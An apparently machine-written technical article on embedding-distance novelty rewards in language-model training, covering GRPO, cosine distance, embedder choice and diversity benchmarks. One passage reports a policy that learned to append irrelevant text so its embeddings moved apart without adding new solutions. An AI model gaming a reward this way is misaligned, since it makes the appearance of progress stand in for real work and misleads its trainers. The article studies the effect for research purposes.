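# Embedding-distance novelty rewards for language model generations

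## What the reward is and how it is computed

An embedding-distance novelty reward is a training signal that encourages a language model to give varied responses. A second, smaller model converts each response into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the training program measures how far that embedding is from those of other responses. The reward increases with this distance. Researchers add this reward to an ordinary one for quality, because training on quality alone tends to make a model repeat a handful of answers.

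### Policies, rewards and groups

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, sampling each from a probability distribution. For any prompt it therefore defines a distribution over whole responses, called the policy in reinforcement learning. A reward is a number assigned to one response. It may come from checking the response against a known answer (1 if correct, 0 if wrong) or from a reward model, a network trained to predict which responses people prefer. Training samples responses, scores them and makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

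A score needs something to stand against. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training method, the standard of comparison is the other responses to the same prompt. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a response's advantage under GRPO as entirely a matter of its value relative to its peers. The trainer samples a group of responses, takes the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of their rewards, and gives response i the advantage

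A_i = (r_i − μ) / σ

A positive advantage makes the response more likely in future and a negative one less likely. If two of four responses are right and two are wrong, the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If all four are right, σ is zero, every advantage is set to zero by convention, and the prompt has no effect on the policy. Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) note in *ExTra* that this happens on easy problems, where the model produces nearly uniform correct answers and the training signal vanishes.

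The formula does not depend on whether two correct responses are different solutions or the same one repeated. The policy can therefore get the maximum reward by always giving the same answer, and it often comes close to doing so. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, asked a model to recommend a city to visit and give a short reason. After GRPO training on a quality reward alone, 97 of 100 samples named Tokyo and three named New York.

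### From texts to distances

A sentence embedding is a fixed-length vector that a trained encoder, the embedder, assigns to a text, which can be a sentence, a paragraph or a page. The embedder is trained to assign nearby vectors to texts with similar meanings. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), which compares models on marketing ideas, uses vectors of 1,024 numbers.

The usual way to compute the embeddings goes back to *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019). BERT, the language encoder it builds on, judged the similarity of two sentences by processing them together, so finding the closest pair among 10,000 sentences took nearly 50 million runs and about 65 hours on one graphics processor. Reimers and Gurevych averaged BERT's outputs into one vector per sentence, then tuned the network on about a million sentence pairs, labelled by whether the sentences contradict each other, one follows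 from the other, or neither. The same search then took only 10,000 runs, or about five seconds, plus a hundredth of a second to compare the vectors. A novelty reward depends on this speed because each new response may be compared with thousands of old ones.

Cosine similarity is the standard way to compare two embeddings. It is the cosine of the angle between the vectors u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

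Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Cosine distance is one minus the similarity, so it runs from 0 for identical texts through 1 for embeddings at right angles to a theoretical maximum of 2. Some designers halve it to keep it between 0 and 1, as *Patch the Distribution Mismatch* (2026) does, so a weight tuned for one convention is off by a factor of two under the other. The preference for cosine is partly habit. Reimers and Gurevych also tried Euclidean and Manhattan distance and got roughly the same results. For vectors of length one, the squared Euclidean distance is twice the cosine distance.

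Cosine distance can also measure how much variety models lose in post-training, the stages that turn a base model (one that has only learned to predict text) into an assistant. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, sampled 16 responses per prompt on 15 tasks from 13 versions of Olmo 3, an open model family. The mean distance between two responses to the same prompt was 0.32 for the base model, compared with 0.12 and 0.11 for the two finished assistants. They conclude that on school mathematics, 16 samples carried essentially no more semantic diversity than one. This matters in practice because people often draw many samples in the hope that one is right.

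Reinforcement learning did not cause most of this loss. In the Olmo 3 version that reasons before it answers, supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) removed 62% of the base model's diversity, and the later reinforcement-learning stage restored a little. When the developers applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, 93% of its diversity remained. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, likewise found that responses were already very similar after supervised fine-tuning and converged only modestly further in later stages.

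Fortier and colleagues place the origin earlier still, in pretraining. They fine-tuned a base model on a small dataset that included one metaphor comparing time to a sandwich, and the model then compared time to a river in 48% of samples. However, five to seven copies of an implausible metaphor were enough to teach it. By contrast, *Narrative Flattening* (2026) cites work that traces the recurring names and settings in machine-written stories to preference data, not pretraining text.

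The dispute matters for novelty rewards because a policy can learn only from responses it samples, so a reward added at the reinforcement-learning stage has to work with whatever variety the earlier stages left. Fortier and colleagues infer that interventions after alignment may not be enough on their own, though the experiments described here did not include training with a novelty reward.

### One training step

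The computation starts with a prompt and a small group of sampled responses. Chen and colleagues use four by default, and Hu and colleagues use six.

The embedder then converts each response into a vector. Designers usually keep its weights frozen while the policy trains, so the same text always receives the same vector. They also choose which text to embed. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026), which uses embedding distance to evaluate models, encodes the response without its prompt and truncates it to 8,192 tokens. Leaving out the prompt makes sense, since text shared by every response would presumably pull the vectors together. Truncation means that two long responses that differ only after the cutoff count as identical.

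The response is then compared with a reference set, the texts it is supposed to differ from. This set can be the group itself, as in *SetPO* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which compares each response with the others sampled for the same prompt. It can also include past samples. Hu and colleagues keep a memory for each prompt that holds the embeddings of earlier responses and those of the current group. A third option is a fixed corpus, such as the base model's responses in *One Model, Many Modes* or the SFGram text collection in *LLM Review* (2026). Both papers use the corpus to measure novelty, not as a training signal.

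The reward encourages different behaviour depending on what each response is compared with. Suppose the policy samples exactly the same group of responses at two successive steps. A score based on distances within the group stays the same, whereas a memory of earlier responses now contains a copy of each one, at distance zero. If responses are compared with a fixed corpus, they could all move to the same point far from the corpus and each would still score well. *SD-E²* (2026) uses a less common design that compares the separate strategies inside a single response.

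The distances then have to become one number per response. The simplest rule is the mean distance to the rest of the group. Take three responses, A, B and C, with these unit vectors (rounded):

- A = (0.927, 0.224, 0.3)
- B = (0.927, −0.224, 0.3)
- C = (0, 0, 1)

The cosine of two unit vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For A and B, this sum is 0.859 − 0.050 + 0.090, or about 0.9. The cosine of C with either A or B is 0.3.

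| Response | Distance to A | Distance to B | Distance to C | Mean distance to the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.1 | – | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.7 | – | 0.7 |

A and B are near-duplicates and score 0.4 each, while C differs from both and scores 0.7. A and B still score more than half as much as C because their distance from C counts toward their scores. Other rules penalize duplicates more. Hu and colleagues use one minus the highest similarity, which would give A and B only 0.1 each. Chen and colleagues score the whole group by the determinant of its Gram matrix, the table of similarities between all pairs.

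The trainer now combines this number with the quality reward, usually after multiplying it by a weight, λ. Suppose all three responses are correct, with quality 1. Under plain GRPO, all three advantages are zero. If the trainer adds novelty before normalising, the rewards become 1 + 0.4λ, 1 + 0.4λ and 1 + 0.7λ, and the advantages become −0.71, −0.71 and +1.41. These advantages are the same for λ = 1 and λ = 0.01, because only the novelty term varies between responses and GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. However small the weight, the policy learns just as strongly to avoid A and B, even though both are correct.

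Hu and colleagues object to this order for a related reason. It ties the novelty reward to the group's mean and standard deviation and can shrink or distort the contribution of correctness. They normalise the quality rewards first and then add the weighted novelty, and Li and colleagues add their diversity credit at the same point. In the example, the advantages would then be 0.4λ, 0.4λ and 0.7λ, so λ directly sets their size, and training reinforces all three correct answers, C most strongly.

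The weight λ also determines how much quality the policy can give up for novelty. If C were wrong, with quality 0, its total reward would be 0.7λ, compared with 1 + 0.4λ for A and B, so C would score higher once λ passed about 3.3. Hu and colleagues prevent this with a gate that gives the novelty reward only to correct responses.

Finally, the trainer updates the policy using only the final reward for each response. It doesn't need the embedder's gradient, so any encoder can be used. The next step repeats the process with a new group of responses sampled from the updated policy.

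Computing the reward adds little to training time. Chen and colleagues timed their method on four kinds of task, with policies of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. A training step took between 2% less and 7% more time than one without the diversity term. The largest increase was in creative writing, where responses were shortest and the step without the diversity term was fastest.

### Where the idea came from

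The reward first appeared in automated red-teaming, where one model learns to write inputs that expose another model's faults. A generator trained only on success soon repeats the few inputs that work. In 2023, Casper and colleagues rewarded their generator for spreading out the embeddings of the tested model's responses. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues, in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models* (2024), applied the idea to the generator's own texts, with a reward that falls as a new text's similarity to all earlier ones rises. They borrowed the principle from curiosity-driven exploration in reinforcement learning, where an agent earns extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. From 2025 the idea moved into general post-training. That year, Chung and colleagues used embedding distance to weight preference training for creative writing, and Chen and colleagues applied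 a group score to summaries, stories, instructions and mathematics. The 2026 methods of Li and colleagues and of Hu and colleagues focus on mathematical reasoning. Interest in rewarding variety has since spread beyond any one measure of it. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) trains a model to produce different kinds of response on request, with a diversity reward that depends on quality.

### Why a distance and not a word count

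Hong and colleagues used SelfBLEU, a score that rises with the overlap in word sequences between a new text and earlier ones. Counting shared word sequences takes less computation than comparing embeddings and is easier to inspect, but it doesn't capture meaning, so they added the embedding term. For example, "The committee postponed the vote" and "Members put off their ballot until later" have no word in common, so a word count treats the second as entirely new.

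Another candidate is token-level entropy, the policy's uncertainty about each next word. Li and colleagues rejected it because it accumulates with length and so favours verbose responses, and because uncertainty about the next word doesn't necessarily lead to a different complete answer.

Measurements of trained models support the worry that generations can vary in wording without varying in meaning. On a story-writing task, Karouzos and colleagues found that lexical diversity rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the assistant that reasons first, while the mean embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A reward based on word sequences would have increased. However, the evidence that the stories converged in meaning is itself an embedding distance, which weakens the finding. On the same task, a classifier that judges whether two texts contradict each other still rated the assistants'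 stories as logically distinct.

The choice of a distance depends on whether it tracks meaning or another property of the text that varies with meaning, and on how easily the policy can increase it. Training reinforces any change that increases the distance, even if the model says nothing new. When Chen and colleagues rewarded only correct final answers, the model learned to solve the problem and then append irrelevant text, which moved its embeddings apart without adding new solutions.

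## Choosing the embedding model

How well embedding distance reflects differences in meaning depends largely on how the embedding model's developers trained it, often years before its use in a reward. The model's weights stay frozen during policy training, so those developers' choices also shape the novelty reward.

### How an embedder is built and trained

Much of the published work on novelty rewards, including Chen and colleagues' paper and *SD-E²*, computes the reward with the same embedder, all-MiniLM-L6-v2. It is a small English model from August 2021, and the software vendor Superlinked's reference page for it lists well over 200 million downloads a month.

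The embedding model all-MiniLM-L6-v2, documented on Hugging Face, first splits a text into word pieces, keeping common words whole and breaking rarer ones into fragments. A six-layer network then gives each piece a vector of 384 numbers that depends on the surrounding text. Pooling averages these vectors into one, which is then scaled to length one. The network has about 22.7 million parameters, roughly 2% as many as the smallest policies that Chen and colleagues trained.

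Averaging word-piece vectors can hide small differences between long texts. Suppose two responses of 200 word pieces share 190 pieces and differ in ten. If the shared pieces average to a unit vector a, and the differing ones to unit vectors b and c, all three at right angles, then the pooled vectors are 0.95a + 0.05b and 0.95a + 0.05c. Their cosine is 0.9025 / 0.905, or about 0.997, so the distance is about 0.003, even if the ten pieces contain the step that makes the two solutions different. Real vectors depend on context, so a changed step also alters the vectors around it and the true distance is probably larger. Still, a short but decisive difference can earn very little reward.

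Scaling two embeddings to length one makes their dot product equal their cosine similarity. Chen and colleagues build their Gram matrix from dot products, and their proof that the diversity term stays bounded assumes unit vectors. Users of an embedder that doesn't normalize its output have to add this step, or the reward will depend on vector length as well as direction.

The training method is contrastive. Developers collect pairs of texts that ought to lie close together, put many pairs into a batch, and compute the cosine similarity between each first text and every second text in the batch. For the pair (aᵢ, bᵢ) the usual loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

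ℓᵢ = −log [ exp(s · cos(aᵢ, bᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(s · cos(aᵢ, bⱼ)) ]

where the sum runs over all second texts in the batch and s is a constant that sharpens the comparison. The loss falls as the true partner becomes more similar to aᵢ than the partners of other texts are.

Suppose s is 20 and the true pair has a cosine of 0.8. If the other two texts in a batch of three have cosines of 0.3 and 0.1, the loss is about 0.00005 and training changes almost nothing. If one of them has a cosine of 0.75 instead, the loss is 0.31, and training pushes that text away. Training therefore pushes two texts apart only when they appear in the same batch as non-partners and their embeddings are already close. In a batch drawn at random from a large collection, most non-partners are about other topics, and two rival answers to the same question will rarely appear together.

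An embedding model learns from its training pairs which differences between texts should increase distance. According to Superlinked, the developers of all-MiniLM-L6-v2 trained it on 1.17 billion pairs, and Hugging Face lists 21 datasets for the model. Training on question-answer pairs draws together texts on the same subject, even if they take different positions, whereas training on pairs of texts by the same author would draw together texts in the same style, even if their subjects differ. The labelled pairs that Reimers and Gurevych used included contradictions, which trained their network to distinguish a claim from its denial. Contrastive training doesn't teach this distinction unless someone includes the denial in the batch.

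### Why answers to one prompt crowd together

If training places an answer near its question, it also places two answers to that question near each other. Let q be the unit vector for the question, or for any other direction that the answers share, such as a topic or a format. Suppose each answer has cosine c with q. Each answer then consists of a part of length c along q and a remainder at right angles to q. Writing r for the cosine between the two remainders, the similarity of the answers is

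cos(answer 1, answer 2) = c² + (1 − c²) r

With c = 0.9, two answers whose remainders have nothing in common (r = 0) have a similarity of 0.81. Even if the remainders point in opposite directions (r = −1), the similarity is 0.62, so all distances lie between 0 and 0.38, although cosine distance can in principle reach 2.

Measurements fit this geometric argument. Answers to the same prompt from the finished assistants that Karouzos and colleagues tested had an average distance of just over 0.1. *SD-E²* treats a strategy as new only if its similarity to every strategy already counted in the same response is at most 0.80. A threshold that high would be of little use if similarities were spread evenly between −1 and 1.

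The width of the range differs between embedders, so settings chosen for one do not transfer to another. If a second embedder gives c = 0.7 for the same answers, those with unrelated remainders have a similarity of 0.49 and a distance of 0.51, compared with a distance of 0.19 under the first. A fixed weight λ, applied after GRPO has normalised the quality rewards, would then give the same variety 2.7 times as much reward.

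Thresholds do worse, because the same threshold can fail in opposite ways under the two embedders. With a threshold of 0.80, two answers with unrelated remainders count as duplicates under the first embedder, where their similarity is 0.81. Under the second, two answers whose remainders overlap heavily (r = 0.6) count as distinct because their similarity is just under 0.80.

*SD-E²* normalises each part of its reward over the whole training batch before adding the parts together. This removes differences in scale between embedders but does not adjust the threshold, which the paper describes as encoder-specific. In tests of thresholds from 0.70 to 0.90, accuracy stayed stable over a wide range. The paper recommends the smallest threshold that yields more unique strategies without lowering accuracy on held-out problems.

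### Which embedders researchers have used

An embedder that ranks existing texts sensibly when used as a metric may still fail as a reward, because a policy trained on its distances will search for whatever increases them. Good performance as a metric is therefore only weak evidence that an embedder will work as a reward.

In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) used embeddings to measure how varied people's writing was. They observe that the field has no standard embedder and millions of candidates, so they named seven in advance and reported results for all of them. Participants wrote short stories or product pitches, with or without an AI assistant, and some were paid for originality and others for quality. Among people who wrote pitches with AI, those paid for originality produced significantly more varied texts than those paid for quality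 on six of the seven embedders. Among people who wrote pitches without AI, the difference was significant on three. A researcher who had picked a single embedder could therefore have reported either a significant difference or no significant difference from the same pitches.

Other papers use a single embedding model. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) trained models to plan a response with short tags for topic, place and the like, which kept more of the base model's variety. They measured this variety on three collections of dialogue prompts with Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, a more recent model with 600 million parameters. For stories, instead of using an embedder, they had a language model label each story by genre, location and six other attributes, and measured how widely the labels spread.

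| Embedder | Role | Where |
|---|---|---|
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | Reward | Chen and colleagues, all tasks; *SD-E²* |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | Reward, in a comparison run | Chen and colleagues |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | Metric | Jo and Raghavan |
| gte-small | Reward, in a comparison run | Chen and colleagues |
| bge-base-en-v1.5 | Reward, in a comparison run | Chen and colleagues |
| bge-large-en-v1.5 | Metric | *Creativity Benchmark* |
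| e5-base-v2 | Reward, in a comparison run | Chen and colleagues |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | Metric | Jo and Raghavan; Springer and colleagues |
| all-MiniLM-L12-v2, embeddinggemma-300m | Metric | Jo and Raghavan |
| Style-Embedding, STAR, ByT5 | Metric, for style | Jo and Raghavan |

*SD-E²* also tried embedders from the BGE and E5 families, to which bge-base and e5-base belong.

The last row of the table lists embedders that Jo and Raghavan chose for their sensitivity to style. Style-Embedding is used to attribute texts to authors, and STAR was built for the style of social media posts. ByT5 processes text as single bytes instead of word pieces, and Jo and Raghavan suggest only that it might capture style. They regard every embedding as a mixture of meaning and style, so a novelty reward that uses a general-purpose embedder also favors a change of voice, though nobody has deliberately set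 the balance between meaning and style.

A style embedder would be a suitable reward for a designer who wants varied voices, for instance in fiction or dialogue. It would reward the wrong thing if the designer wants varied content, but it can still help as a second metric. If training moves responses far apart on a style embedder and hardly at all on a general one, the policy has probably learned to vary its style rather than its ideas. The designer could also remove the style directions from the embedding, though this has its own difficulties.

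### The input limit

By default, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 discards everything after the first 256 word pieces, according to its Hugging Face model page. Those 256 word pieces are roughly 200 words of English.

If an embedder truncates its input at 256 word pieces, two 500-piece answers that share their first 256 pieces have a distance of exactly zero, even if they go on to recommend opposite courses of action. Two answers that open differently and then recommend the same thing in the same words receive the full distance between their openings. A policy trained this way earns its novelty reward in the first half of each answer, although the conclusion usually comes at the end. The problem grows with length, and in a 4,000-piece chain of reasoning the embedder processes about 6% of the text.

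Chen and colleagues allowed responses of up to 128 tokens for short stories, 256 for mathematics and news summaries, and 512 for general instructions (the Dolly dataset). Policies and embedders split text differently, but their token counts are close enough to compare. The embedder's default input limit hardly matters for the first three tasks, but the longest Dolly responses were about twice that limit. Many answers may have been shorter, so we can't tell from the maximum how many were truncated.

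*SD-E²* avoids most of the problem by computing one vector per strategy instead of one per response. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, its trained model wrote an average of 291 tokens across 9.8 strategies, or about 30 tokens each. On the much harder AIME, an American mathematics competition, it averaged 710 tokens across 2.6 strategies, or about 270 each, including the markup and the final answer. A per-strategy design can therefore still reach the limit when individual strategies are long.

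A useful side effect of truncation is that a policy cannot raise its reward with irrelevant text that starts after the embedder's token limit. This gave little protection in the mathematics runs of Chen and colleagues, where answers were at most 256 tokens long and any padding after the solution fell mostly within that limit.

Very short texts also cause problems. When Jo and Raghavan tracked stories as people wrote them, they excluded drafts under 200 words because embeddings of short fragments may be unstable or biased. For product pitches, they set the minimum at 75 words. *Creativity Benchmark*, by contrast, embeds marketing insights of fewer than ten words. The distance between two such phrases depends on only a few word vectors, so one unusual word can change it a lot.

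### What happens when the embedder changes

Chen and colleagues tested the effect of the embedder most directly, by training policies with their method, Diversity Quality Optimization (DQO), and changing only the embedder in the reward. The table shows two of the four tasks. Distinct-4 is the share of four-word sequences that are unique among ten responses. Quality is a reward model's score on Dolly and a percentage on GSM8K.

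| Task | Embedder in the reward | Distinct-4 | Quality, one response | Quality, best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | none (quality reward only) | 0.64 | 5.65 | 8.39 |
| Dolly | all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 0.69 | 5.92 | 8.74 |
| Dolly | all-mpnet-base-v2 | 0.72 | 5.75 | 8.57 |
| Dolly | gte-small | 0.68 | 5.89 | 8.50 |
| GSM8K | none (quality reward only) | 0.32 | 76.8 | 87.9 |
| GSM8K | all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 0.42 | 76.3 | 91.2 |
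| GSM8K | all-mpnet-base-v2 | 0.39 | 76.5 | 90.9 |
| GSM8K | bge-base-en-v1.5 | 0.39 | 77.4 | 90.4 |

The DQO paper concludes that the method is robust to the choice of embedder, and in one sense the results support this. Every embedder raised distinct-4 and the quality of the best of ten responses above the baseline, and none ruined quality on any of the four tasks.

However, the differences between embedders are not small compared with the effect of the reward. On Dolly, gte-small raised distinct-4 by 0.04 and mpnet raised it by 0.08. In news summarisation, single-response quality was 11.08 with MiniLM and 10.39 with mpnet. It is hard to tell whether gaps of this size are real, because Chen and colleagues report the single-response quality of the MiniLM policy on Dolly as 5.92 in this comparison and 6.56 in two others with the same settings. That difference of 0.64 is nearly four times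 the widest quality gap between embedders on Dolly.

A larger limit is that all the diversity figures in this comparison measure wording: the shares of unique single words and unique four-word sequences, and two scores for overlap in wording between responses. The comparison therefore shows that three different rewards led to similar variety in wording, but it cannot show that they led to the same kind of variety in meaning. One policy might have learned to change the subject and another to change the phrasing, and both could have ended up near 0.7. MiniLM and mpnet also both come from the Sentence-Transformers collection, so some of their agreement may reflect a shared approach to training.

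A stricter test would measure the diversity of each trained policy's outputs with the embedders not used in its reward. If a policy trained on MiniLM distances looked equally varied on mpnet distances, and vice versa, the robustness claim would have evidence behind it.

### What the embedder costs

The embedder adds little training time because it processes a whole response in one pass, while the policy generates the response token by token. In the timings of Chen and colleagues, the embedder added at most 7% per step.

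*SD-E²* reports a larger figure, an 11.8% increase in training time. Training took about 18 hours on one graphics processor with a baseline that only counted strategies, and about 20 hours with the embedding reward. Embedding the strategies took about 0.30 seconds per step and comparing them took another 0.01, which adds up to about 39 minutes over 7,500 steps, or about a third of the extra two hours. Longer responses may explain part of the rest, since the model trained with the embedding reward also wrote more tokens per answer.

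Larger embedders take more time and memory, though still little compared with a policy. Frank and Afli (2025), in *PTEB*, timed three sizes of Qwen3-Embedding on the same sentence-similarity texts. The 0.6-billion-parameter version took 135 seconds and 1.1 gigabytes of memory, and the 8-billion version took 263 seconds and 14.1 gigabytes. The larger one agreed somewhat better with human similarity ratings, but it was no less sensitive to wording, losing 5.0 points when Frank and Afli paraphrased the texts, compared with 4.2 for the smaller.

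### The choices in order

Language and length are the first things to check because they can rule out embedders. An English embedder is poorly suited to rewarding answers in other languages, and *SD-E²* notes that its encoder may distort the diversity score for text in other languages or from unfamiliar domains. To check length, the designer can count the tokens in the untrained policy's responses with the embedder's tokenizer. If many responses exceed its limit, the designer can choose an embedder that accepts longer texts or embed parts of each response separately.

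The choice also depends on what the embedder's training pairs had in common. For varied content, a general-purpose embedder is the usual starting point. If the task depends on distinctions that its training pairs probably ignored, such as opposite conclusions on one subject, ten or twenty hand-written pairs of responses will show whether its distances reflect them. The result of that test matters more than the embedder's rank on a public leaderboard. Frank and Afli warn that repeated tuning on a fixed set of tests can inflate leaderboard scores.

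Among embedders that pass, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 has the strongest record for short English responses. Two published rewards use it, it adds little time, and the replacements that Chen and colleagues tried brought no consistent gain. Its drawbacks are its age and its input limit. On Dolly, all-mpnet-base-v2 gave more varied wording than MiniLM but slightly lower quality. Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B is more recent and does well on benchmarks, but it has been used here only as a metric. It is therefore a good second embedder for checking a policy trained on MiniLM distances, as long as it isn't also used in the reward.

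The reward weight and any threshold should be set last because they depend on the earlier choices. Embedding a few hundred responses from the untrained policy, grouped by prompt, shows the actual range of distances. If most lie between 0.05 and 0.20, a threshold of 0.30 will reject nearly all responses and one of 0.03 will pass nearly all of them. The embedding model has to stay the same for the whole run. If it changes, a design that stores the embeddings of earlier responses will compare vectors from two different spaces, and the distances will be meaningless.

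## What the distance responds to

Embedding distance tracks differences in meaning more closely than word overlap does. However, it also changes when only the wording differs, and it is least reliable at ranking several responses to the same prompt, which is the comparison GRPO makes.

### A test with known answers

Testing a diversity measure requires sets of responses whose diversity is already known. In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, Tevet and Berant (2020) had crowd workers write such sets. Each worker read a short context and wrote five responses, as different as possible in content and structure. The worker then picked one of the five and rephrased it five times, keeping the content and changing the form. The original five responses form a high-diversity set, and the rephrasings form a low-diversity set.

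One of the contexts is the question "So what did I miss in the first 20 minutes?" A high-diversity set of answers includes "Pretty much everything" and "Why do you even care?", while a low-diversity set contains five versions of "Not much." The wording varies in both sets, so a measure that responds only to wording should score them about the same.

The workers did this for three tasks: ending a four-sentence story, replying to a Reddit comment, and completing a line from three words of film dialogue. Each task had 100 sets of each kind.

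Tevet and Berant score a measure in two ways. The first is Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, between the measure's scores and the labels, which is 1 when both rank the sets in the same order and 0 when the rankings are unrelated. Because the label has only two values, a measure that separated the two kinds of set perfectly, with no tied scores, would reach a ρ of only about 0.87. The second is the accuracy of the single cutoff that sorts the most sets into the right kind. Guessing gives about 0.5. This accuracy is slightly inflated because the cutoff is chosen on the same sets it sorts.

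Many existing measures compare only two texts at a time, so Tevet and Berant define a general way to turn any similarity score into a diversity score for a set S. It is the average similarity over all pairs, with the sign reversed:

D(S) = −(1 / number of pairs) · Σ sim(sᵢ, sⱼ), summed over all pairs i > j

With cosine similarity, D(S) is the mean pairwise cosine distance minus one, so it ranks sets exactly as mean distance does. The similarities between the three example responses A, B and C were 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3, which average 0.5, so D = −0.5. Their distances of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.7 also average 0.5. The test therefore applies directly to rewards that average the distances within a group, and less directly to those that use only the nearest neighbour.

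Averaging over pairs may itself lose information. In a separate test on Reddit replies, people's ratings of whole sets agreed better with the known answer (ρ = 0.81) than their averaged ratings of every pair did (0.74). The pair ratings also cost three times as much. However, they covered sets of only five responses, which may explain part of the difference in agreement.

### Embeddings against word counts

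The table compares three measures on the sets the workers wrote. Distinct n-grams is the share of word sequences in a set that are unique, averaged over sequences of one to five words. Sentence-BERT is the negated mean cosine similarity of sentence embeddings. The human score averages ratings from ten people who had not written the sets. Each cell gives ρ followed by threshold accuracy.

| Measure | Story endings | Reddit replies | Three-word prompts |
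|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct n-grams | 0.57 / 0.77 | 0.34 / 0.67 | 0.33 / 0.68 |
| Sentence-BERT | 0.77 / 0.90 | 0.59 / 0.79 | 0.68 / 0.81 |
| Human ratings | 0.85 / 0.95 | 0.63 / 0.81 | 0.78 / 0.89 |

Sentence-BERT sorted the sets with accuracy 12 to 13 percentage points higher than distinct n-grams, and came within 2 to 8 points of the human raters. This is the best evidence that embedding distance follows meaning.

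The distinct n-gram score still did better than guessing, because people who say something different nearly always use different words. Some of Sentence-BERT's success could therefore also come from wording. To find out how much, Tevet and Berant collected 6,000 sets and built a harder subset from about half of them. They sorted the sets by distinct n-gram score, split the list into groups of 40, and drew equal numbers of high- and low-diversity sets from each group. Within this subset, the distinct n-gram score does no better than guessing.

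Sentence-BERT's accuracy was 0.87, 0.83 and 0.90 on the full collection and 0.80, 0.76 and 0.85 on the subset, where overlap in word sequences was no longer a cue. Its accuracy fell by 5 to 7 points but stayed far above 0.5, so it responds to more than that overlap. The subset still contains some wording cues, since a different word-overlap measure reached 0.60 on the three-word prompts. Human raters beat Sentence-BERT by 5 to 6 points on a sample of 200 sets per task from the subset.

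The ranking reversed when language models wrote the sets. Tevet and Berant sampled ten responses per context at temperatures from 0.2 to 1.2, where a higher temperature makes each word choice more random, and measured how well each score tracked temperature. The correlation ρ was 0.76 to 0.91 for distinct n-grams, 0.65 to 0.80 for Sentence-BERT and 0.69 to 0.81 for human raters. They conclude that temperature mostly changes the form of a text and not its content.

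In the samples, a model at a temperature of 0.25 ended a story about a fire by repeating "It was a fire". At 1.1 it produced broken sentences about mechanics and shells. Sentence-BERT's distance rose with temperature, but the test can't distinguish new ideas from new wording or nonsense. Human raters marked down varied sets of poor quality until the instructions told them to ignore quality, whereas cosine distance includes no penalty for poor quality.

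These results only partly apply to a novelty reward. The responses are single sentences, while a policy may write several hundred words. The low-diversity sets are also an easy case, since one writer rephrased one response five times. A group sampled from a policy contains intermediate cases, which the labels don't cover. For example, two essays may make the same argument with different examples.

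The test also used a different embedder, bert-large-nli-stsb-mean-tokens. Its name indicates that its developers tuned it on sentence pairs labelled for contradiction and then on pairs that people had rated for similarity. The similarity training is very close to the task in the test. all-MiniLM-L6-v2 was trained on a much larger and more varied mix, so its accuracy on these sets could be higher or lower.

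Like embedders, people find it hard to separate meaning from form, at least in short replies. Tevet and Berant asked some raters to judge only the variety of form, which was meant to be about equal in sets with high and low variety of content. On Reddit replies, these raters' scores still correlated with the content label at ρ = 0.56, compared with 0.67 for raters asked about content.

### A newer rival and a flaw in the labels

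*I've Seen How This Goes* (Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng, 2026) applies a measure that uses no embedder to these datasets. A base model reads all the responses in a set, one after another, and the measure is its surprise at the last one, meaning the number of bits per byte it needs to predict that response given the others. If the responses repeat each other, the last one is easy to predict and the surprise is low.

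Random characters are hard to predict too, so they multiply this surprise by a coherence factor:

score = C · a, where C = 2^(−h)

Here *a* is the surprise at the last response after the others, and *h* is the average surprise when the model reads each response alone. Suppose *h* is 1 bit per byte, so *C* is 0.5. If *a* is 0.8 bits per byte, the set scores 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. If the other responses are paraphrases of the last one and *a* is only 0.2, the set scores 0.1. Random text has a very high *h*, so *C* falls almost to zero.

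Khoriaty and colleagues used a base model with 3 billion parameters and averaged over 50 orderings of each set. Their measure had lower threshold accuracy than Sentence-BERT in all nine comparisons, by 3.0 to 16.9 percentage points (they report the relative gap, 3.7% to 21.0%). The gap was smallest on one collection of three-word prompts (0.785 against 0.815) and largest on story endings in the harder subset (0.634 against 0.803). A base model with 30 billion parameters didn't close the gap.

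The result counts in favour of embeddings, because Khoriaty and colleagues chose their formula after seeing its results on the whole benchmark, which should have helped it. However, they reused the Sentence-BERT scores from the original release and did not run a newer embedder. The retest therefore shows that the old embedding scores are hard to beat, but it does not measure embeddings independently.

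Khoriaty and colleagues also found a flaw in the datasets. The low-diversity sets are paraphrases of one response that the worker selected, and the selected responses were often specific, dramatic endings. A base model assigns lower probability to such endings than to the ordinary continuations in the high-diversity sets. The researchers attribute this difference to content rather than length.

The coherence factor, C, is computed from each response separately, without comparing responses, so it can't measure diversity. Yet C alone reached an accuracy of 0.643 on the story endings in the harder subset, slightly higher than the full measure. The label can evidently be predicted in part from properties of individual responses.

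The flaw probably matters less for embeddings, since cosine distance doesn't depend on how surprising a text is, but it could still raise their scores indirectly. Five rephrasings of a dramatic ending are likely to share an unusual event or object, which would make their vectors more similar than those of five rephrasings of a bland ending. If so, Sentence-BERT's 0.80 on those stories overstates how well it would recognise paraphrases of ordinary answers. Nobody has measured the size of this effect.

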